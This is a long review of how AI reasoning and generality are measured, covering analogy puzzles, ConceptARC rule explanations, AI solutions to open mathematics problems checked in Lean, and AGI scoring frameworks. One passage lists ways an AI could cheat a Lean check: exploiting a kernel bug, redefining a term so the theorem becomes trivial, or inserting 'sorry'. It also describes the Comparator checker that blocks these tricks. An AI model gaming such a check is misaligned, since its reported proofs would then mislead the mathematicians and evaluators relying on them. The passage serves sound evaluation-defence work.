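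The ordinary alphabet appears many times in a language model's training data, so a tester can invent a new order, such as q d m a t. If qdm becomes qda, then dma should become dmt, because the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it in the new order. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet would answer dmb.

In 2022, Webb and colleagues published a paper that began a dispute about what success on such problems shows. They gave letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 university students, and the model scored higher on average, mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a three-by-three pattern of numbers. The researchers had designed these puzzles for the study, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. They concluded that the model had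 an "emergent ability to reason by analogy".

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) argued that these methods could not establish that a model can reason without prior training, and reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell published similar findings in early 2024 and extended them that November. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people as well as the models. The complications in the table are changes such as doubled letters or a reversed order. Accuracy is averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, but the tests with two or three complications did not use symbols.

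| Solver | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, and fell most with symbols. The hardest problems are of little use for measuring robustness, because both people and models did poorly on them even with the ordinary alphabet.

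Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that spring to the two critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the models' weakness was in counting, because an altered alphabet requires a solver to work out each letter's position. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, the shuffled alphabet included the stretches "w b f z t" and "v g m", and the model had to work out what kwbf becomes if qahv becomes qahm. It wrote code to find the positions, calculated that the last letter had moved two places, and correctly answered kwbt.

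With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the people in the study, and without it significantly worse. It answered 70 of 120 problems correctly, and 23 of its 50 errors (46 per cent) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's early study. For example, if xklyw becomes xylkw, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the invented alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. A solver who uses the swapping rule on the next string is marked wrong. The model did equally well with a new shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the published one.

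The counting explanation is only partly convincing. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning first, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the code. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets, and many of the simplest problems need little more than that.

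Lewis and Mitchell's extended study also found a failure that has little to do with counting. In the original digit matrices, the missing number was always in the bottom right corner. When the researchers moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was in all nine positions. Its choices in the story analogies also depended on the order of the answers. In Webb and colleagues' own data, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first, but in only 11 of 18 when it came second.

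The two sides' results are compatible. With suitable means, GPT-4 could infer a relation in an unfamiliar alphabet, but small changes that people hardly noticed could stop it from doing so.

### Newer models

Ordinary letter-string problems now separate systems much less than they did. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on three-letter strings. After seeing two examples, both could solve most problems that move the last letter forward in the alphabet. Moving the first letter back was harder, and one model, a version of Google's Gemma, got the changed letter right in only 23.6 per cent of cases. People also recite the alphabet more easily forwards than backwards, so this asymmetry is not necessarily a sign of a different kind of thinking.

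*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B still fell as the alphabet departed further from the ordinary one. Llama-3.1 is not a reasoning model, however, and there seem to be no published results for the leading reasoning models of 2026 on Lewis and Mitchell's problems. These models probably do much better than GPT-4 did in 2024, because they reason before they answer and can often run code, but nobody appears to have shown whether they still do worse with altered alphabets than with the ordinary one.

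The closest evidence from a recent reasoning model comes from the ARC puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", leaving the rules unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and from 23 to 15 per cent on those of ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, suspect that training on ARC material had fitted the model to the usual digits. Symbols may also be harder for a model to read in large grids, although replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's small matrices.

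### Correct answers from unintended rules

A correct answer to an analogy problem does not show which relation the solver used. In their main experiment, Beger and colleagues, of Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. Each puzzle uses the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 and depends on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

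The researchers gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model to produce the grid and state its rule in words. They compared these rules with the ones the puzzles' designers intended. They classed a rule as unintended if it fit all the examples but missed the intended concept, and as wrong if it did not fit the examples. The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text and could run code. Apart from those in the second column, the figures are shares of the correct answers.

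| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When answers with unclear or missing rules are excluded, people gave the intended rule for 91 per cent of their correct answers. So o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but used an unintended or wrong rule for more than a quarter of its correct answers.

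In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. The colours are coded as arbitrary numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code and remove the first two. This also fitted the examples, but it produced a wrong grid.

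Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, because they account for the examples. But an unintended rule is less likely to work on the next case, even if, as a defender of the models can argue, the designers' rule is just the one that people prefer. The published percentages imply that o3 produced the right grid about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55 per cent when it stated an unintended one. Some of this difference may be because o3 used unintended rules more often on harder puzzles.

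The comparison with people is limited because the human participants saw coloured pictures, while the models received numbers, which lent themselves to numerical shortcuts. No one has tested whether people given rows of numbers would use the same shortcuts. The models' rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of cases. The shares in the table therefore describe general tendencies, not fixed methods for particular puzzles.

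A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. The researchers found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. This makes the rule useful evidence, though a model could still produce a rule afterwards to fit its grid.

Checking a model's explanation can also reveal ability that its score does not show. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent, so it sometimes found the rule but got the grid wrong.

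A tester can rely less on explanations by giving several test grids for each rule, because a shortcut that works on one may fail on the next. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids for less than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

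That low figure does not by itself show that the models used shortcuts. A solver who knew every rule but made a careless mistake on one grid in ten would complete all ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). The pattern of mistakes is more informative, because random slips suggest carelessness, while failures on every grid where a shortcut gives a different answer suggest that the solver used the shortcut. Mondorf and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so their results do not show how those would do.

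### Finding the source case

Letter strings and ConceptARC present the cases to compare side by side. In real work nobody points out the relevant earlier case, and there is much less evidence about whether AI systems can find it. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a 2024 test of analogies between whole stories, using 340 matching pairs produced by human annotators. Larger models did better, but their advantage shrank as the stories became longer. The models tested included GPT-4, so the results are now old. To test whether a system can find the relevant case, a tester could give it one story from such a collection and ask it to pick the match from all the others.

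Finding a source case also involves rejecting one that only looks relevant. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that contain a trick with similar questions that do not. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8 per cent of the riddles correctly, but only 30.1 per cent of the questions without a trick. In 77.8 per cent of the trials without a trick, it applied the inventive reasoning that suits a riddle. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer of the riddles correctly (81.3 per cent) but more of the plain questions (61.6 per cent). Of the models tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided the error. Most of the models thus transferred a familiar kind of solution without being told to, but the surface form of the question misled them.

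A better test would adapt Gick and Holyoak's design to new problems. The tester might first have a system help a rower measure her speed on a river with an unknown current. The solution is to row the same stretch in both directions and average the two speeds, which cancels out the current. After a dozen unrelated tasks, the system would have to help a jury that always favours whichever of two singers performs second. The jury can cancel out this bias in the same way, by repeating the contest in the opposite order and averaging each singer's scores.

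A well-read system may already know this remedy for an unfair jury, so the tester needs three success rates. One comes from fresh copies of the system that never met the rower, one from copies that met her but received no hint, and one from copies that also received a hint. The share of the possible benefit that the system obtains unprompted is

(success without a hint − success without the source case) ÷ (success with a hint − success without the source case).

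If the three rates are 10 per cent for fresh copies, 40 per cent without a hint and 80 per cent with one, the share is 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 per cent. The tester can calculate the same figure for people and compare the two. The machine's result will depend on whether its harness keeps the rower's case available. Webb and colleagues observed that GPT-3 returned to its original answer to the radiation problem once the general's story was no longer in its input, and wrote that it had "learned nothing from processing the analogy".

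### Learning across fields

There seems to be no direct published test of whether learning in one field speeds a leading AI system's learning in another. The closest recent work is theoretical. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) studies simplified networks that learn facts about similar things. A network can extend a new property of one thing to another if it learns that the two are alike before it learns the property, or at the same time. If it learns the likeness afterwards, the transfer fails. These results concern single facts in simplified networks, so they do not show whether learning chemistry, for example, would help a system learn cookery.

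A direct test would measure the saving in practice:

saving = 1 − (practice needed after learning the other field ÷ practice needed without it).

If a system needs 200 examples to reach a fixed standard in a new field, but only 120 after studying a related one, the reduction is 40 per cent. Other copies of the system should first study an unrelated field for the same length of time, to check whether practice in any field would help. The main difficulty is finding two fields that are new to the system, since commercial models have been trained on text about almost every established subject.

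The ARC-AGI-3 games could provide a small version of this test. A tester could let a system play ten of the private games and keep its notes, then check whether it needs fewer moves in an eleventh than a copy that has played none of them. The games would have to share some relations but look different. ARC Prize may already have the data for a human baseline, because its participants attempted about six games each on average. Its records should show whether people became more efficient from one game to the next, and by how much.

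## Testing on problems that nobody has solved

A system cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Solving one is also valuable in itself, unlike solving a puzzle with a known answer, which matters only as a sign of some other ability. Open problems in mathematics have therefore become a popular test, and in 2026 AI systems solved several that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

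The announcement of a solution usually leaves out much of what a judge needs to know. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that hardly anyone had gathered this evidence under controlled conditions, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) recount in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians guided the system. A judge has to establish:

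- that the problem really was open
- that the solution is correct
- how much people contributed, including through earlier work that the solution builds on
- how many attempts failed, and what all the attempts cost
- which system did the work.

A solution to an open problem may contain little that is new. In the extreme case, the model reproduces an answer from an old, forgotten paper. More often, the solution combines known techniques in a new way, as much human research does. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell such a change from an important new idea.

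A project called First Proof uses problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published, so testers know that each problem has a solution and roughly how hard it is. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received a passing answer from at least one system. But thirty experts had to referee the 39 answers, and the organisers would need to repeat that work for every new system.

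### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When the research organisation Epoch AI released its benchmark, 652 of them remained unsolved (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many are obscure, and some turned out to be easy once anyone tried them, so Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Anyone who solved one of these could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

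The system works without human help or internet access, though it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

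Astra also solved a third problem, Problem 1, in the same run, but too expensively to count. Erdős posed it in 1931, and it concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^n.

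This solution cost $405. Epoch's software let Astra exceed its budget because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software used Sol's, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs afterwards and excluded problem 1 from the score. They also report that further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, solved problems 548 and 571, so the success rate depends heavily on which attempts one counts.

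| What is counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the official run within $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| The same run, including problem 1 | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Problems that Astra solved in any of Epoch's attempts | 5 of 68 | 7.4% |
| Astra's attempts at the 61 problems it tried more than once | 14 of 192 | 7.3% |
| Astra's attempts at problems 74 and 126 only | 10 of 10 | 100% |
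| Problems that anyone had solved by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 | 25% |

A company that published only the solutions to problems 74 and 126 could truthfully report ten successes in ten attempts. The official 2.9 per cent is the fairest figure for comparing models, because every model had the same chance. It is also the best guide to how Astra would do on another problem of this kind with $300 to spend. The five solutions show more fully what Astra can do, but the other models had no extra attempts, so nobody knows how many they would have solved with the same help.

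The cost per solution also varies. A full run at $300 a problem costs about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two official solutions. All of Epoch's attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems.

The cost and number of attempts are unknown for the last row of the table. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of these solutions to a single release of proofs by OpenAI in October. Future models may train on those proofs, so Epoch plans to compare these models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

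The scores probably understate mathematical ability, because a system may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work went into proving a known theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

### What a Lean check guarantees

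Lean's kernel is a small program that checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps. If the proof passes, mathematicians can be almost certain that the statement in the file is true. They still have to check that the statement matches the problem they wanted to solve.

Resolving a formal statement of a problem does not always solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 Erdős statements written in Lean, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously solved only four. Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of numbers, which can mean several things. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, but the claim remains open for a third.

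A system could also cheat. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) asked how anyone would know that an AI had not exploited a bug in Lean. An AI might also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or use the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Epoch uses a checker called Comparator to block these tricks. It compares the theorem and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users must still trust the kernel and Comparator.

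### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether the speed of a flow that starts out smooth can grow without limit in a finite time.

The institute accepts a solution to any of four versions. Two ask for a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two ask for an example of a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's theorem gives such an example, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest and the fluid's speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that this result does not resolve the unforced versions.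 *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says those versions are what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. A judge could therefore accept the Lean proof completely and still need to explain which question it answers.

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learnt little from its 166 dense pages. Lei and Ren have since rewritten the first part of the construction in a more readable form in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026). They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the step that cancels the remaining error with rapidly oscillating pulses. Rebuilding a proof is a serious check,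 because an author who has to explain every step is likely to notice a gap, but it is not a formal verdict.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not given one either. In September it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, still referred to "claims" and announced no award. The institute's rules require a solution to be correct and to have gained broad acceptance through understanding, and it considers slow evaluation valuable. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

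Outsiders can check a Lean proof much faster than they can understand it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and admitted he had not mastered all of it. Within about a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library used several independent checkers to certify both the statement and the proof, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

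Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed that month to have found a breakdown in an unforced fluid. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Nobody else can check the whole argument until they release it.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model that found its Navier–Stokes proof. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A judge should count the two groups separately, and someone must still check that the formal statement in each Lean proof matches the original problem. Even if all 722 results are correct, nobody can calculate the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it attempted.

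### Who did the work

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) stresses that an ability shown by several systems together does not necessarily belong to any one of them. The discovery is therefore evidence about the internal model, or about the group of some 10,000 copies that exchanged messages while working on the problem, rather than about Astra.

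OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They gave the agents that solution, replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and used another AI program to pass useful ideas between groups. This steering required judgement about which problem and which ideas were promising, but it didn't require anyone to supply the proof.

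The proof also owes much to earlier mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of smooth layers, but the layers' combined force was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes making the force smooth as the remaining obstacle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had overcome it for fluids without viscosity, with help from several AI models, and published hours before OpenAI. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work beforehand. It also says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

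OpenAI disclosed more about its failures than companies usually do. It tried all six open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. It solved one of the six, but moved agents away from the rest before they had a full chance. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens the agents produced. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, while an outside estimate was close to one million.

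Human contribution is harder to measure when a model works from a scientist's unpublished findings. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have added little if those findings already contained the central idea, but its contribution could have been large if they contained only puzzling measurements.

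Dated laboratory notes and the full conversation would help settle such a dispute. A tester could also give the measurements, without the group's interpretation, to fresh copies of the model that had not trained on the published result. If the copies reached the same conclusion, the model probably did not need the group's interpretation.

### Research without a mechanical check

Mathematics is unusual because a program can confirm a finished answer. In most research, experts have to decide whether an experiment addressed the right question and whether its result supports the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6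 Sol, ended similarly.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people and have referees mark them all without knowing who wrote each one. Still, the results suggest that a system can carry out every technical step of a project without producing research that specialists accept.

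Choosing a problem is often harder than solving it. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the statement of an important intermediate result than to prove it.

### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 to check whether a machine can originate something. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not. A system passes if it produces something its designers cannot explain from their knowledge of how they built it. The result must also come from a process the system can repeat, not a hardware fault.

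The test made more sense when programmers wrote a system's rules by hand. Nobody can trace in detail how a large neural network produces most of its output, including its mistakes, so a model can pass by inventing a false quotation as easily as by proving a theorem. The result also depends on how detailed an explanation must be. Designers can always give a general explanation, such as that they trained the model to write correct proofs. If researchers later worked out the detailed mechanism, the same model would no longer pass, even though it had not changed.

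A more useful test is whether experts can trace the ideas in a solution to earlier work. Bloom has begun to do this for Astra's solutions. After a first look, he and Adamczewski think Astra's six successful attempts at problem 74 contain three different arguments. This makes it less likely that Astra was repeating one stored proof, though each argument could still combine familiar techniques.

### Whether an AGI would have to succeed

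Most educated adults have never solved an open problem, and few mathematicians would expect to solve one of Bloom's 68 problems in three days. As with the Einstein test, failure therefore counts against a system being AGI under Hassabis's definition, but hardly at all under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Success does not prove AGI either, because a narrow program can find a proof by searching. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, and EQP could do nothing outside formal logic. Mathematics is especially suitable for such searches because a system can produce thousands of faulty arguments and use a mechanical checker to find the one that works. OpenAI's search was also enormous. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years.

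Astra is a better candidate for AGI than EQP was because it is not a specialised theorem prover. The same model writes software and learns unfamiliar games, and it solved Erdős problems about both graphs and whole numbers. But the evidence that Astra is general comes mainly from its abilities outside mathematics, and a system with extensive mathematical training might solve the same problems while being poor at much else.

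Solving open problems would be stronger evidence of generality if the problems came from very different fields. A judge could decide in advance on a list that included, say, a conjecture about graphs and an undeciphered script, then give one unmodified system the same budget for each problem and publish every attempt. A search method built for proofs would not help with the script. Specialists would have to check whether the proposed reading made sense of inscriptions the system had not seen.

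## Checking breadth: ability profiles and everyday work

A single hard test is quite informative about a person, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). Machines need not follow this pattern. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned full marks for mathematics in one assessment and none for remembering anything from one day to the next. Researchers have found that models trained with more computing power tend to be better at most things, but this doesn't guarantee that any model has every ability a person has. A judge can look for gaps by testing many abilities separately, or by setting real work that requires several at once.

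### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues provide a marking scheme with their definition of AGI. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, and only a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain how the Cold War ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
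| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
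| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability combines several narrower ones. GPT-5 earned its six points for hearing for speech recognition and the quality of its own voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart. It earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently from memory, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In on-the-spot reasoning, it lost half the points for discovering rules and the single point for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must work out the rule after being told only "right" or "wrong". This game resembles ARC-AGI-3, so more recent models would probably do better.

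The zero for long-term memory storage is the most disputed score. Developers often compensate by putting large amounts of text into the model's input or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and cannot hold the material that builds up over days or weeks of work.

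The scheme lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. It need not become obsolete when systems saturate a particular benchmark, but two graders may choose different tests and reach different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Combining uneven scores

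GPT-5's total of 57 matches that of an imaginary system that scored 5.7 on every ability, although the two would behave very differently. The table compares four ways of combining scores out of ten. The second column shows GPT-5 if its memory storage score rose from 0 to 3, and the third shows an imaginary system with nine perfect scores and one zero.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory | Nine tens and a zero |
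|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.7 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Median | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The mean suits a view of intelligence in which strengths make up for weaknesses. It is reasonable for an employer who can give the system only the work it does well. The median describes a typical ability, but it is a poor guide to generality because it ignores how bad the worst abilities are. A system can have a perfect median score even if it remembers nothing from the day before.

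The minimum fits the view that an AGI must have every human cognitive ability, as Hassabis requires. The geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, fits the view that abilities multiply together to produce a result. If a job requires both reading a drawing and remembering the client's wishes, a complete failure at either ruins the job.

The choice of rule for combining scores does not affect which systems qualify as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a system has a mean of ten only if every score is ten, and then all four rules agree. It affects only how close to AGI an imperfect system appears to be. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead. They describe a system with 90 points and no long-term memory as having a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

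Fares Fourati, of the Saudi university KAUST, proposes a single number that penalises uneven profiles. It uses the generalised mean of *n* scores s₁ to sₙ,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p),

where *p* controls how far a strong score can compensate for a weak one. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. Lower values give more weight to the weakest scores, until the result approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

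The penalty cuts the score of the system with nine tens and a zero to about 38 per cent, against 90 per cent by the ordinary mean. Its size also depends on an arbitrary choice. The formula is undefined when a score is zero and *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, when the true figure is zero. No test of memory is precise enough to determine which floor is right, yet with the scores in the table, a floor of one millionth gives 15 per cent and a floor of one hundredth gives 39 per cent. (Fourati gets 16 per cent rather than 15 because he also takes GPT-5's total as 58.)

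The result also depends on how finely the examiner divides the abilities. When Fourati applies a geometric mean to the narrower abilities within hearing, GPT-5's hearing score falls from about 60 per cent to nearly zero, because it failed the tests of rhythm and music. Many people would score very low on those tests too. The more abilities an examiner adds, the more likely any system or person is to score zero on at least one.

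Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, where different versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent. His figure of 24 per cent for GPT-5 is closer to those results than 58 per cent is. This is weak support, since percentages from unrelated scales can agree by chance. ARC-AGI-2 also does not test long-term memory, the gap that most lowers GPT-5's score on his measure. A judge who needs to know whether a system has a serious gap will learn more from the ten separate scores.

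### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind that has no overall score. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation covers speech, text and movement. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

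An assessment has three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should come from held-out sets, vary in format and difficulty, and target one ability at a time, so that a failure shows what is wrong. An independent body audits the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone has at least finished secondary school.
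3. For each faculty, the examiner calculates the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

The third stage can change how good a score looks. A system that correctly answers 80 per cent of questions about everyday social situations may seem to have done well, but if 95 per cent of adults score higher, it is only at the fifth percentile. On difficult logic problems, a score of 40 per cent could beat almost everyone.

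Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people may be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real share must be higher because people's abilities are related, but a system that reached the median in every faculty would still have a more even profile than most adults. Hardly anyone would meet a requirement to reach the 99th percentile in every faculty.

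This weakens any argument that a machine is not an AGI simply because it has some below-average ability, since most people have one too. The argument is stronger when the machine has a severe gap that healthy people don't normally have. A healthy adult may have a poor memory, but will normally remember on Tuesday that he started a new job on Monday.

Levels of AGI, an earlier scheme published by Google DeepMind in 2023, ranks systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The highest level, "superhuman", means outperforming everyone. The scheme put the chatbots of the time at the lowest level of general AI, "emerging".

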